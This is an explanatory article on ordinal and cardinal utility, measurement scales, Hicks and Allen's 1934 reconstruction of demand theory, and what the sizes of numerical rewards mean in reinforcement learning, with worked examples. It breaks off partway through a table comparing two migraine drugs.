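# Ordinal and Cardinal Utility: The 1934 Hicks and Allen Argument and the Meaning of Numerical Rewards in AI

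## What is the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility?

Utility is a number that economists and decision theorists assign to an option to represent a person's preferences. With ordinal utility, the preferred option gets the higher number, but the distance between two numbers has no significance. With cardinal utility, the distances also matter once someone has picked a unit and a zero, so we can say that a person's step up from coffee to tea is twice as large as the step up from water to coffee. The distinction became central to economics after 1934, when the British economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone. It now also applies to AI, because engineers train some AI systems with numerical rewards, and it is an open question whether those numbers mean anything beyond their order.

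### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

Both kinds of utility start from a preference ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. A utility function u represents the ordering if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y.

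Many functions can represent the same ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0.5. An increasing transformation is any change to the numbers that keeps their order, such as squaring them when they are all positive. A positive affine transformation is a much narrower kind of change that multiplies every number by the same positive constant and then adds a constant, f(x) = ax + b with a > 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example (multiply by 9/5, add 32).

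These two families of changes give the exact definitions. In the terms of Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, a utility function is ordinal if it is unique up to any increasing transformation, and cardinal if it is unique up to a positive affine one. "Unique up to" means that changes of the stated kind lose nothing and that any other change does. Ratios of differences are what a cardinal function adds. If every number u becomes au + b, the constant b cancels out of each difference and a cancels out of the ratio of two differences:

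[f(w) − f(x)] / [f(y) − f(z)] = [u(w) − u(x)] / [u(y) − u(z)]

Squaring does not guarantee this. Older economic writing is harder to follow on this point because, as Baccelli and Mongin note, economists long used the terms "numerical", "measurable" or "quantitative" utility without agreeing on which changes to the numbers were allowed.

### Scales, and a test of which statements mean something

Psychologists had the same trouble with sensations. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure the strength of a sensation, such as how loud a sound seems to a listener. When the committee reported in 1940, its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the matter by classifying scales according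 to how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Three of his types of scale matter for utility.

An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any increasing transformation. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond by observing which mineral scratches which. Diamond's 10 and corundum's 9 show that diamond is harder, but not how much harder. An interval scale keeps its meaning only under positive affine transformations. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, since both the size of a degree and the location of zero are conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because zero on that scale does not mark an absence of temperature. A ratio scale, such as length, has a zero that does mark absence,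 so only the unit is a matter of choice. Converting inches to feet divides every length by twelve, so a plank that is twice as long as another stays twice as long.

Cardinal utility is measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Because the scale has no natural zero, even a cardinalist cannot meaningfully say that one outcome is twice as good as another, but can say that one improvement is twice as big as another.

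The physicist Norman Campbell denied that ranking was measurement, because he held that order alone has too little structure to justify using numbers. Stevens counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement. This disagreement is largely about the word "measurement". The substantive issue is which conclusions the numbers support, and Suppes and Zinnes (1963) give a test for this in *Basic Measurement Theory*. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if it keeps its truth value under every permitted change of the numbers.

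They apply the test to the weather. Suppose yesterday's maximum was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. In Celsius, those temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees, a ratio of about 1.15. The statement "today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" fails the test because it is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Now take three days at 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. The ratio is the same in Celsius, so a statement about it passes.

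"Meaningless" is a technical term here. People can understand the claim that today was 1.10 times as hot, but its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The test doesn't forbid particular operations, such as addition, on particular scales. Suppes and Zinnes show that on an interval scale one may compare January's average temperature with February's, even though averaging involves adding, but one may not compare the sum of two days' temperatures with the temperature of a third day. For example, with readings of 1, 2 and 2, the first two add up to more than the third, but they no longer do if the zero is shifted so that every reading drops by 1.

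### One ranking, three sets of scores

Suppose a person ranks five flats from A (worst) to E (best), and a letting agent records the ranking as scores from 1 to 5. The table shows those scores, their squares, and the scores after multiplying by 10 and adding 20.

| Scores | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Times 10, plus 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

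"D beats C" is true in every row. "The step from D to E equals the step from A to B" is true of the original scores, where both steps are 1, but false of the squares, where the steps are 9 and 3. "C is as good as the average of A and E" is also true of the original scores, where C and the average are both 3, but false of the squares, where C is 9 and the average is 13. With square roots of the original scores, C is better than the average, at 1.73 against 1.62. So a ranking alone doesn't determine whether C is better than, worse than or equal to the average of A and E.

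All three statements hold in the last row, which is a positive affine transformation. "E is five times as good as A" does not hold there, because 70 is not five times 30.

Which rows are permitted depends on how the agent got the numbers, and can't be determined from the arithmetic alone. If the agent only asked which of two flats the person preferred, the squared scores represent the answers as accurately as the original scores do. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes the values is not even an interval scale.

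People who write down scores often intend more than a ranking. In the textbook chapter *Utilities*, two friends choose among four books. Alice scores them 4, 3, 3 and 1, and Bob scores them 4, 2, 2 and 1. Both lists rank the books the same way, so they are identical as ordinal utilities. Yet Alice seems to place the middle books close to her favourite, while Bob seems to place them close to the bottom. Giving that difference a definite meaning requires information about Alice and Bob beyond their rankings. Even then, Alice's 4 and Bob's 4 would not necessarily represent the same amount of anything, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero.

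Researchers routinely average ordinal scores. For example, a survey asks people to rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, and the analyst reports the mean, although there is no obvious reason why the step from 5 to 6 should equal the step from 6 to 7. Stevens thought banning this practice would do no good, since it often leads to fruitful results, but he added that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. However, nobody can tell from a ranking alone how unequal the steps are.

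### Reward, return and policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the field's textbook introduction.

A robot has two moves in an orchard. After each move it receives a numerical reward of 0 for picking nothing, 2 for picking a pear, or 3 for picking a melon. The pear tree is beside the robot, and the melons are one move away. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The robot could follow a policy of picking a pear on both moves, or one of walking on the first move and picking a melon on the second. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with delay, but we can ignore this in such a short task. The pear policy has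 a return of 2 + 2 = 4 and the melon policy has a return of 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot should pick pears.

Suppose the designer meant the numbers only to rank a melon above a pear and a pear above nothing. Squaring the rewards preserves that ranking but changes the best behaviour. The rewards become 0, 4 and 9, so the pear policy returns 8, the melon policy returns 9, and the agent should now walk to the melons.

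Squaring the rewards can also change the agent's choice when outcomes are uncertain. Most tasks are uncertain, so the agent maximises its expected return, which the course page *Policies and Value Function* describes as the average outcome across all possible futures. Suppose the robot has one move and can take either a pear or a closed crate that holds a melon half the time and is otherwise empty. With the original rewards, the pear is worth 2 and the crate is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot takes the pear. With the squared rewards, the pear is worth 4 and the crate 4.5, so it takes the crate.

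A positive affine change to the rewards doesn't alter the result here. With rewards of 20, 40 and 50, pears still win both comparisons. (If one policy takes more steps than another, even the added constant can change the order, for the same reason that the comparison of two days' temperatures with a third's failed.) Squaring the totals after the adding and averaging are done also keeps the pear policy ahead, since 4 and 3 become 16 and 9. The agent needs only the order of whole policies to pick one, but it computes that order from rewards for single events, so the sizes of those rewards matter.

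Standard reinforcement learning adds rewards across time and averages them across chance, and a bare ranking of events supports neither operation. If the rewards express only a ranking, then what the agent learns to do depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If they express more, we should be able to say where the extra information came from. The field has mostly taken the numbers as given. A set of notes on Sutton and Barto's book, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the "reward hypothesis" as a core axiom. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected value of a cumulative sum of rewards, which assumes that rewards can be added.

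### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about cardinal utility often conflate three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether utility exists as a quantity of satisfaction that someone feels. The second is whether a person's choices reveal the size of that quantity. The third is whether a given theory needs the size.

Classical and early neoclassical economists generally took for granted that utility was satisfaction. Baccelli and Mongin identify the denial of this as one of three tenets of ordinalism, the doctrine that only ordinal utility is legitimate. Ordinalists treat a utility function as merely a formal representation of preferences. This tenet concerns only what "utility" means, and leaves open whether the feeling of satisfaction exists and whether it comes in amounts.

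The other two tenets are that preferences only rank options, and that choices reveal only that ranking to an observer. These are easy to confuse, because someone who chooses tea over coffee shows which they prefer but not by how much. Baccelli and Mongin keep the two claims separate because a person might strongly prefer tea to coffee, and weakly prefer coffee to water, without any ordinary purchase revealing the difference in strength.

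Mineral hardness is a useful comparison. The scratch test only ranks minerals, but the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow hardness to be measured on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. A procedure that returns only a ranking is therefore poor evidence that a ranking is all there is. It is also no evidence that there are sizes behind the ranking, and hardness got its ratio scale because someone found a better procedure. A strict operationalist would reject the comparison. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On that view, scratch hardness and Vickers hardness are two concepts, and utility has no size unless there is a procedure for measuring it. Most later philosophers found that position too strict, partly because it makes it hard to explain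 how one method of measuring a thing can be more accurate than another.

Some theories need only the order of the utilities, while others also need the size of the differences between them. Economists found early in the twentieth century that a preference ordering is enough to recover the essentials of consumer demand. Expected utility theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, so changing the numbers can change which option has the highest expected utility, even if the outcomes stay in the same order, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to such changes too.

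The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. An economist can believe that pleasures differ in intensity, hold that purchases show only their order, and write a theory of demand that does not use intensity. The designer of the orchard robot, by contrast, need not suppose that the robot enjoys a melon, and she has no choices to interpret because she wrote the rewards herself. But her algorithm depends on the sizes of the rewards, and behaves differently if a pear is worth two-thirds of a melon than if it is worth four-ninths. If she wants the rewards to reflect what other people care about, she has to get the numbers from those people, and then it matters a great deal whether their choices reveal how much more they value one thing than another or only which they prefer.

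## What did Hicks and Allen argue in 1934?

Hicks and Allen (1934) argued in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* that someone who watches people shop can learn how they rank bundles of goods, but not how much utility each bundle gives them. They also argued that a theory of consumer demand needs only the ranking. Neither idea was new, but Hicks and Allen went through the existing theory one concept at a time and replaced those that depended on the size of utility. Hicks wrote Part I in words and diagrams, and Allen's mathematical version followed three months later as Part II.

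### The theory they inherited

In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras based the value of a good on its marginal utility, which is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit. According to Moscati's *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (2005), Jevons assumed that marginal utility is positive, falls as a person gets more of the good, and doesn't depend on how much the person has of anything else. Total utility is then the sum of the utilities of the separate goods. Two traders stop exchanging when, for each of them, the ratio of the goods' marginal utilities equals the rate at which the goods exchange. Walras derived demand from the same assumptions, and Alfred Marshall's demand curves also relied on them, because they guarantee that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

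The assumption that utilities add up is implausible for goods like bread and butter. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth let utility depend on all the goods together and invented indifference curves, each of which joins the bundles that a person ranks equally. But he still treated utility as a quantity and proposed measuring it in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice.

Histories usually call these early writers cardinalists. In *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* (2011), Moscati found that the three founders had a more demanding idea of measurement. They thought that measuring a thing meant finding its ratio to a unit, such as a foot for length, so they looked for a unit of utility. That would put utility on a ratio scale, whereas cardinal utility in today's sense needs only an interval scale. The weaker notion grew out of a later discussion. In *How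 Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati traces that discussion to a remark by the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto about ranking changes from one bundle of goods to another.

Several people saw before 1934 that much of economics could do without a measurable quantity of utility. In *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), the American economist Irving Fisher objected to Edgeworth's unit, arguing that no physicist would define the unit of force as the least muscular effort a person can feel. He pictured each bundle as a point in a space with one axis for each good, with an arrow at each point showing the direction in which the person would most like to move. Fisher showed that prices and purchases depend only on the directions of the arrows, so their lengths can be anything. To explain prices, an economist therefore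 doesn't need to compare one person's utility with another's, or one person's marginal utility at two different bundles. It also doesn't matter whether the arrows add up to a total utility, or where the zero of that total lies.

Fisher left open the possibility that utility could be measured. In his preface to the 1925 reprint, he announced that he would soon publish a first attempt to measure marginal utility from statistics and discuss its use in setting income tax rates.

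Pareto went further in his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906; French edition 1909). He made preference the basic notion and utility an index of it, although he still thought measurement required a unit, according to the book chapter *Ordinal Utility*. Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises reached an ordinal view independently in Austria between 1907 and 1912, when they rejected Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's claim that economists could find such a unit.

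In 1913 the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson published an article that explains demand with indifference curves. Ghosh (2014), in *W. E. Johnson and Some Historical Notes on the Early Contributions*, quotes him as writing that "this impossibility of measurement does not affect any economic problem", because economics needs only the ratio of one marginal utility to another. Ghosh is partial to the view that Johnson preceded Hicks and Allen, but the passage supports him on this point. In 1915 the Russian statistician Eugen Slutsky worked out how a price change affects demand for any number of goods. His article, in an Italian journal, went almost unread until the 1930s, and Hicks and Allen did not know of it when they wrote.

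None of these authors fully gave up cardinal utility. Moscati points out that Pareto kept using diminishing marginal utility after showing that it had no definite meaning. Johnson wrote of equal increments of utility. Slutsky saw that people's behavior could not settle whether two goods were complementary under the accepted definition, and suggested that people might be able to tell by introspection.

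The vocabulary was unsettled as well. Schmidt and Weber (2008), in *On the Origins of Ordinal Utility*, look for the idea's origins in the work of Andreas Heinrich Voigt, who published a book on number and measure in economics in 1893. Hicks put both "ordinal" and "cardinal" in quotation marks in 1934. He used "cardinal" loosely, to mean that utility is a measurable amount. Nobody had yet used the word in its exact sense, in which the numbers are fixed up to a positive affine transformation. Moscati (2013), in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis, 1909-1944*, notes that this kind of utility was not originally called "cardinal".

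### What purchases leave undetermined

Hicks began with Pareto's result because he thought many readers had missed its significance. Pareto had stated the result in the main text of the *Manual* and left the proof to the mathematical appendix.

If we know a person's utility function, we can work out how she ranks any two bundles, and with two goods we can draw the ranking as a set of indifference curves. But we can't recover the function from the curves, because many functions produce the same ones. Any variable can serve as an index of utility if it stays the same along each curve and increases from a lower curve to a higher one. So if a function u fits the ranking, any increasing transformation F(u) fits it too. A shopper who picks the best bundle she can afford therefore picks the same one whether we describe her by u or by F(u). Observing her choices at other prices or incomes can't distinguish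 the two functions, because they predict the same choice for every possible budget.

The curves are like contour lines on a map with the heights erased and only a mark to show which way is up. Hicks and Allen give three ways to number five successive positions: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; 1, 4, 9, 16, 25; or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. Hicks remarked that an unknown constant would not matter much, and that doubling every number would only change the unit. The problem comes from transformations like squaring, which keep the order but change the relative sizes of the gaps, as happened with the scores for the five flats.

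Hicks said that Pareto had done more than recommend a new method. Pareto had proved that people's observable conduct can reveal a scale of preferences but cannot determine one particular utility function.

### From marginal utility to the marginal rate of substitution

If total utility has no definite size, neither does marginal utility. Suppose a shopper ranks bundles of x loaves of bread and y pounds of cheese by the product xy. With u = xy, the marginal utility of bread is y, which stays the same however many loaves she has. With u = log(xy), it is 1/x, which falls as she gets more bread. With u = (xy)², it is 2xy², which rises. All three functions rank the bundles the same way, so her purchases cannot show whether her marginal utility of bread diminishes.

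Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that just compensates a person for losing a marginal unit of another. It equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities, and it doesn't depend on the choice of F. By the chain rule, replacing u with F(u) multiplies both marginal utilities by F′(u), and this factor cancels:

F′(u)·uₓ / F′(u)·uᵧ = uₓ / uᵧ

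Here uₓ and uᵧ are the marginal utilities of bread and cheese. For our shopper, the ratio uₓ/uᵧ is y/x under all three functions. If she has 10 loaves and 5 pounds of cheese, she would trade a very small amount of bread for cheese at a rate of half a pound per loaf.

Hicks admitted that the change of name was tiresome and that the whole theory could be written with the ratio of marginal utilities. He wanted the new term because the two marginal utilities have an "almost irresistible tendency to wander apart". Economists who start with the ratio soon end up discussing one marginal utility alone, or comparing the marginal utility of bread at one bundle with that of cheese at another, and in both cases F′(u) no longer cancels.

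The old rule for a shopper's best purchase is easy to restate using the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which she is just willing to trade one good for another. If a loaf of bread costs 5 and a pound of cheese costs 10, she can give up a loaf and buy half a pound of cheese with the money. If her own rate differs from this, she can gain by buying more of one and less of the other, so at her best bundle her marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices.

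Diminishing marginal utility was harder to translate. Hicks and Allen replaced it with the principle that the more a person has substituted cheese for bread, the more cheese it takes to make up for the next loaf. Our shopper starts with 10 loaves and 5 pounds of cheese, and stays on the indifference curve where xy = 50. The shopper needs 0.56 pounds of cheese to make up for losing the first loaf, 0.69 for the second, and 0.89 for the third. On a diagram, the curve bends towards the origin, a shape economists call convex. Hicks and Allen called this property "increasing marginal rate of substitution". Most textbooks call it "diminishing" because they follow the curve in the opposite direction.

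Pareto had at first added a condition that looked like an equally good translation, which was that extra cheese, with no loss of bread, should also raise the amount of cheese needed to replace a loaf. That condition fails whenever bread is an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer, because someone with plenty of cheese may care less about bread. Hicks dropped the condition because inferior goods are common and a general theory can easily include them.

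Convexity is more important. Suppose a person dislikes mixing and ranks bundles by x² + y², with both prices equal to 1 and an income of 10. At five units of each good, her marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio. But this bundle scores only 50, while spending everything on one good scores 100, so equating the two ratios gives the worst way to spend her income. A person who settles on some of both goods must therefore be on a convex part of an indifference curve. Hicks acknowledged that assuming convexity everywhere was "a serious assumption", and kept it because he knew of no significant facts against it.

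The theory also became more precise. Few economists had dared to ask how fast marginal utility falls, but it now made sense to ask how fast the marginal rate of substitution increases. Hicks and Allen used the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities divided by the percentage change in the marginal rate of substitution, as the person moves along one indifference curve. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for goods that a person uses only in fixed proportions. For our shopper it is exactly 1, because her marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio y/x.

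In the new terms, for example, Marshall's assumption of a constant marginal utility of money means that the rate at which a person would trade bread for money depends only on how much bread she has. Extra income would therefore not change how much bread she buys. A household budget survey could show that this is false, whereas nobody could check Marshall's original version by looking at behaviour.

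### Complementary goods

Edgeworth and Pareto called two goods complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. In mathematical terms, the test is the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y, which measures how the marginal utility of x changes as y increases. Allen showed that this sign can depend on the arbitrary choice of utility function. For an index F(u), the cross-derivative is

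F′(u)·uₓᵧ + F″(u)·uₓ·uᵧ

where uₓᵧ is the original cross-derivative. F′ has to be positive, because the index must increase with preference. F″ can have either sign and any size. By choosing it suitably, an economist can make the whole expression positive or negative, unless one of the marginal utilities is zero because the person has had enough of that good.

In the shopper example, each function in the table increases with the product xy, so all three have the same indifference map and predict the same purchases at every price.

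| Utility function | Marginal utility of bread | Cross-derivative | Verdict of the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | y | 1 | Complementary |
| log(xy) | 1/x | 0 | Independent |
| −1/(xy) | 1/(x²y) | −1/(x²y²) | Competitive |

Pareto had shown that the utility function was arbitrary, but as Hicks and Allen point out, he did not notice that his test for complementary goods was arbitrary too. The table also shows a problem with Jevons's separate utilities. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, the shopper's utility is a sum of independent parts under one function but not under the other two, so whether her utilities add up depends partly on which function we choose.

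The replacement test uses only the indifference map, and it needs at least three goods. With two goods, a person who stays equally well off can get more of one only by giving up some of the other, so the goods are always substitutes to some degree.

Suppose a person who consumes tea, milk and bread gives up some bread for just enough extra tea to stay equally well off, and keeps the same amount of milk. Because she now has less bread, she would normally need more milk than before to make up for losing another slice, in which case milk competes with tea. But the extra tea might make milk so much more useful that she would need less milk than before, in which case milk is complementary with tea against bread. Milk and bread cannot both be complementary with tea, because the extra tea has to replace something.

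The economist J. Huston McCulloch later recovered Edgeworth and Pareto's criterion by using more information than Allen did. He started from a ranking of the wants that goods satisfy and from how each good serves those wants. This does not contradict Allen's proof, which assumes only a ranking of bundles of goods.

### The demand formula

The central result concerns how much a person's purchases of a good respond to its price. Hicks and Allen defined the price elasticity of demand with a minus sign built in, so that an elasticity of 2 means purchases fall by about 2% when the price rises by 1%. The income elasticity is the percentage increase in purchases when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. If k is the share of income that the person spends on the good, then for two goods

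price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution

Allen proved this from two conditions, that spending equals income and that the marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio. He differentiated both with respect to the price. Neither condition contains a utility function. A shorter derivation shows where the two terms come from.

Suppose the price of bread rises by 1%. The shopper spends a share k of her income on bread, so she is worse off by about k per cent of her income. This loss reduces her purchases of bread by k times the income elasticity, which is the first term.

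We can find the other term by supposing that someone makes up the loss, so that she stays on the same indifference curve. Let X and Y be the percentage changes in her bread and cheese. For a small movement along the curve, the value of what she gains equals the value of what she gives up, so kX + (1 − k)Y = 0. The price ratio has risen by 1%, so her marginal rate of substitution must also rise by 1%. By the definition of the elasticity of substitution, σ, the ratio of cheese to bread then rises by σ per cent, so Y − X = σ. Solving the two equations gives X = −(1 − k)σ.

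Suppose the shopper has an income of 100, bread costs 5 and cheese costs 10. She ranks bundles by xy, so she buys 10 loaves and 5 pounds of cheese, spending 50 on each, which makes her share k equal to 0.5. A 1% rise in income would raise her purchases of bread by 1%, so her income elasticity is 1. Her elasticity of substitution is also 1. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Direct calculation gives the same result, because she always spends half her income on bread and so buys 50/p loaves at price p.

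We can see both effects if the price of bread drops from 5 to 4. She now buys 12.5 loaves instead of 10. Her old bundle would cost only 90, so the price cut has in effect given her 10 to spend. If someone took that 10 away, she would spend half of the remaining 90 on bread and buy 11.25 loaves. Substitution therefore accounts for 1.25 of the extra loaves, and the gain in real income for the other 1.25. (This way of cancelling the gain is Slutsky's. For a large price change it differs slightly from keeping her on the same indifference curve.)

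Every quantity in these calculations would be the same if we described her preferences by log(xy) or −1/(xy). She has a definite price elasticity even though her utility has no definite size, which is strong evidence that demand theory doesn't need the size.

The formula also shows when demand could rise with price, the case that Marshall had attributed to Robert Giffen. The substitution term is always positive, so for that to happen the income term has to be negative and large enough to outweigh it. For example, if a household spends 60% of its income on bread, with an income elasticity of −0.5 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, its price elasticity is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, so it buys slightly less bread when bread gets cheaper. Hicks expected this only among poor people who spend much of their income on one inferior good and have no close substitute for it. Moscati reports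 that Johnson and Slutsky had explained the case before Hicks and Allen. Johnson showed in 1913 that any such good must be inferior, and Slutsky traced the case to an income effect larger than the substitution effect.

The formula extends to many goods with a small change. If the prices of the other goods stay fixed relative to one another, those goods can be treated as a single composite good, and the elasticity of substitution is then between bread and that composite.

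### When small trade-offs do not fit together

Hicks and Allen assume that a person has definite marginal rates of substitution at each bundle, which is weaker than assuming a preference ordering. With two goods, we can always join these small trade-offs into indifference curves. With three or more goods this may fail, as Fisher noticed in 1892. The conditions under which it succeeds are called the integrability conditions.

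An invented example shows how a person's valuations can fail to fit any utility function. A woman always values a loaf at one coin, and a pat of butter at as many coins as she has loaves. She starts with one loaf and buys a pat of butter for one coin. She then buys a second loaf for one coin. With two loaves, she now values the butter at two coins and sells it for that price. Finally, she sells the second loaf for one coin. By her own valuations, each trade leaves her exactly as well off as before, yet she ends up with her original loaf and an extra coin. No ranking in which more money is better can agree with all four valuations, so she has no utility function, not even an ordinal one.

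Hicks and Allen, who each wrote one half of the paper, differed in how seriously they took this possibility. Hicks wrote that the problem fascinated mathematical economists but was of doubtful economic significance, and that we may probably assume the conditions hold. Allen wrote that they do not always hold, "or even usually". Allen may have been thinking of arbitrary mathematical functions and Hicks of real people's preferences, but neither offered any evidence about shoppers. Allen derived the demand formula without assuming integrability, so it holds either way. If integrability does hold, complementarity is also symmetric. For example, if milk is complementary with tea against bread, then tea is complementary with milk against bread to the same degree.

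Allen also examined a case with still more structure, in which the marginal rate of substitution between any two of three goods depends only on the amounts of those two. The utility index then has the form F(a(x) + b(y) + c(z)), a function of a sum with one part for each good. Something like the old marginal utility curves returns, because the percentage rate at which each curve rises or falls is now definite. If we leave out F and write utility as the plain sum, the numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero. But we can't determine F from purchases, because any increasing function of the sum fits the person's choices equally well.

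### How far the argument reaches

Hicks's argument for "the immeasurability of utility" is about conduct, though the phrase can sound like a claim about the mind. Neither he nor Allen claims in the paper that people's satisfaction lacks an amount. Allen wrote that a utility function can serve "only as an index, and not as a measure" because many functions fit the same choices. Many functions would still fit those choices even if every shopper felt a precise quantity of pleasure.

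Some later writers did make the stronger claim. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* holds that psychological magnitudes cannot be measured because they have no objective, extensive unit, one we can lay end to end like a ruler. This argument differs from Pareto's and is weaker, because thermometers measure temperature on an interval scale even though we can't lay degrees Celsius end to end.

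The paper also may not have removed much psychology. Moscati reads it as an attempt at behaviourism, because Hicks and Allen built their theory on the marginal rate of substitution, which an observer could in principle discover, instead of replacing cardinal utility with ordinal utility. He thinks the attempt failed. The theory assumes that people want more of both goods and that indifference curves are convex, and he finds both assumptions hard to justify without referring to what people enjoy. Paul Samuelson had made a similar complaint about convexity in 1938. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the theory needs cardinal utility. Preferring more of a good, or preferring a mixture, is a fact about how a person ranks bundles, so the assumptions are ordinal even if our reasons for believing them are psychological.

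Economists soon rediscovered Slutsky's article, and in 1936 Allen showed that its results did not depend on cardinal utility. Hicks then restated the theory in *Value and Capital* (1939), using an ordinal utility function from which the marginal rate of substitution follows as a ratio of derivatives. This simpler version became standard. Hicks also appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that economists should not assume a quantity of utility because they can explain market behaviour without one. He allowed that this argument did not refute someone who had other grounds for believing that satisfaction is measurable.

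The case for dropping measurable utility as an unnecessary assumption depends on what the theory has to explain. Edgeworth had already argued against Pareto that theories of public finance and industrial conciliation relied on measurable utility, and that this was a reason to keep it. Hicks answered in a footnote that economists could drop the assumption without losing those theories. They could construct more general ones and recover the traditional teaching as a special case by adding "a particular ethical postulate". Edgeworth's argument shows at most that measurable utility would be useful, not that anyone can measure it. The drawback of Hicks's reply is that a conclusion about taxation that had seemed to rest on facts about satisfaction would now rest partly on an ethical choice. The paper doesn't address the separate problem of whether a ranking can support judgements about the welfare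 of different people.

Hicks hoped that the ordinal approach would be especially fruitful in the economic theory of the state and the theory of risk. He thought that applying "the same logic" to risk was fundamental to any progress in economic dynamics. However, the proof he took from Pareto covers only choices between bundles that a person is sure to receive, so it doesn't establish his claim that any increasing series would do as well as any other "so far as the actual behaviour of any individual can possibly show". Suppose someone can have the third of his five positions for certain, or an even chance of the first or the fifth, and chooses whichever has the higher average utility. As with the scores for the flats, the two options tie if the positions are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the gamble has the higher average if we square those numbers. Watching people gamble might therefore distinguish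 two series that watching them shop never could.

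## What can be concluded from a ranking alone?

A ranking is enough to find a best option on any finite menu, provided that the outcome of each option is certain. Because the ranking is complete and transitive, it covers every pair of options and contains no cycles, so at least one option ranks at least as high as all the others. Consumer demand works the same way, with every bundle a shopper can afford as the menu.

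We can also infer a ranking from choices. Lecture slides from Columbia University prove that a person's choices fit a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy two axioms, α and β. Under α, someone who picks an option from a menu also picks it from any shorter version of the menu that still includes it. A diner who orders fish when the restaurant offers fish, steak and pasta, but switches to steak when the pasta runs out, violates this axiom. Under β, if two options tie for best on a menu and more options are added, either both are still among the best or neither is. An observer can therefore check whether someone's preferences form a ranking before asking whether those preferences also have sizes.

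### Rankings that no utility function represents

We can easily put numbers on a finite ranking by scoring each option by how many options it is at least as good as. This is harder with infinitely many options, such as bundles containing any fraction of a loaf. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that, for bundles of goods, it is enough for the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if someone strictly prefers one bundle to another, a small enough change to either bundle doesn't reverse the preference. For more general sets of options, Debreu also needed a condition on the set itself, roughly that some list of options, numbered first, second, third and so on, includes options arbitrarily close to every option in the set.

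Debreu's counterexample shows why continuity matters. Suppose a shopper always prefers the bundle with more bread and considers the cheese only when two bundles contain exactly the same amount of bread. Economists call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. She prefers 10.1 loaves and no cheese to 10 loaves and 5 pounds of cheese. She would still prefer the first bundle if it had 10.01 or 10.001 loaves, but her preference reverses if it has exactly 10.

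No utility function can represent her ranking. If one did, then for each amount of bread, the bundle with 2 pounds of cheese would get a higher number than the bundle with 1 pound, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different amounts of bread could not overlap, because any bundle with more bread would get a higher number than any bundle with less. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for each possible amount of bread. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in a list, but no list includes every possible amount of bread.

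The shopper can still choose, since she spends all her money on bread. So a person can choose by a ranking that has no utility function, not even an ordinal one. If goods come only in whole units, the shopper's ranking does have a utility function. We can score x loaves and y pounds of cheese as x + y/(y + 1), which gives 2 for two loaves alone and 1.99 for one loaf with 99 pounds of cheese.

### What the order leaves out

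Suppose a woman who gets migraines prefers no pain to slight pain, and slight pain to severe pain. Drug A completely stops three out of four attacks but leaves the fourth severe. Drug B makes every attack slight. The table compares the drugs using two sets of scores that both fit her ranking.

| | Severe 1, slight 2, none 3 | Severe 1, slight 9, none 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Step from severe to slight, compared with slight to none | Equal | Eight times as large |
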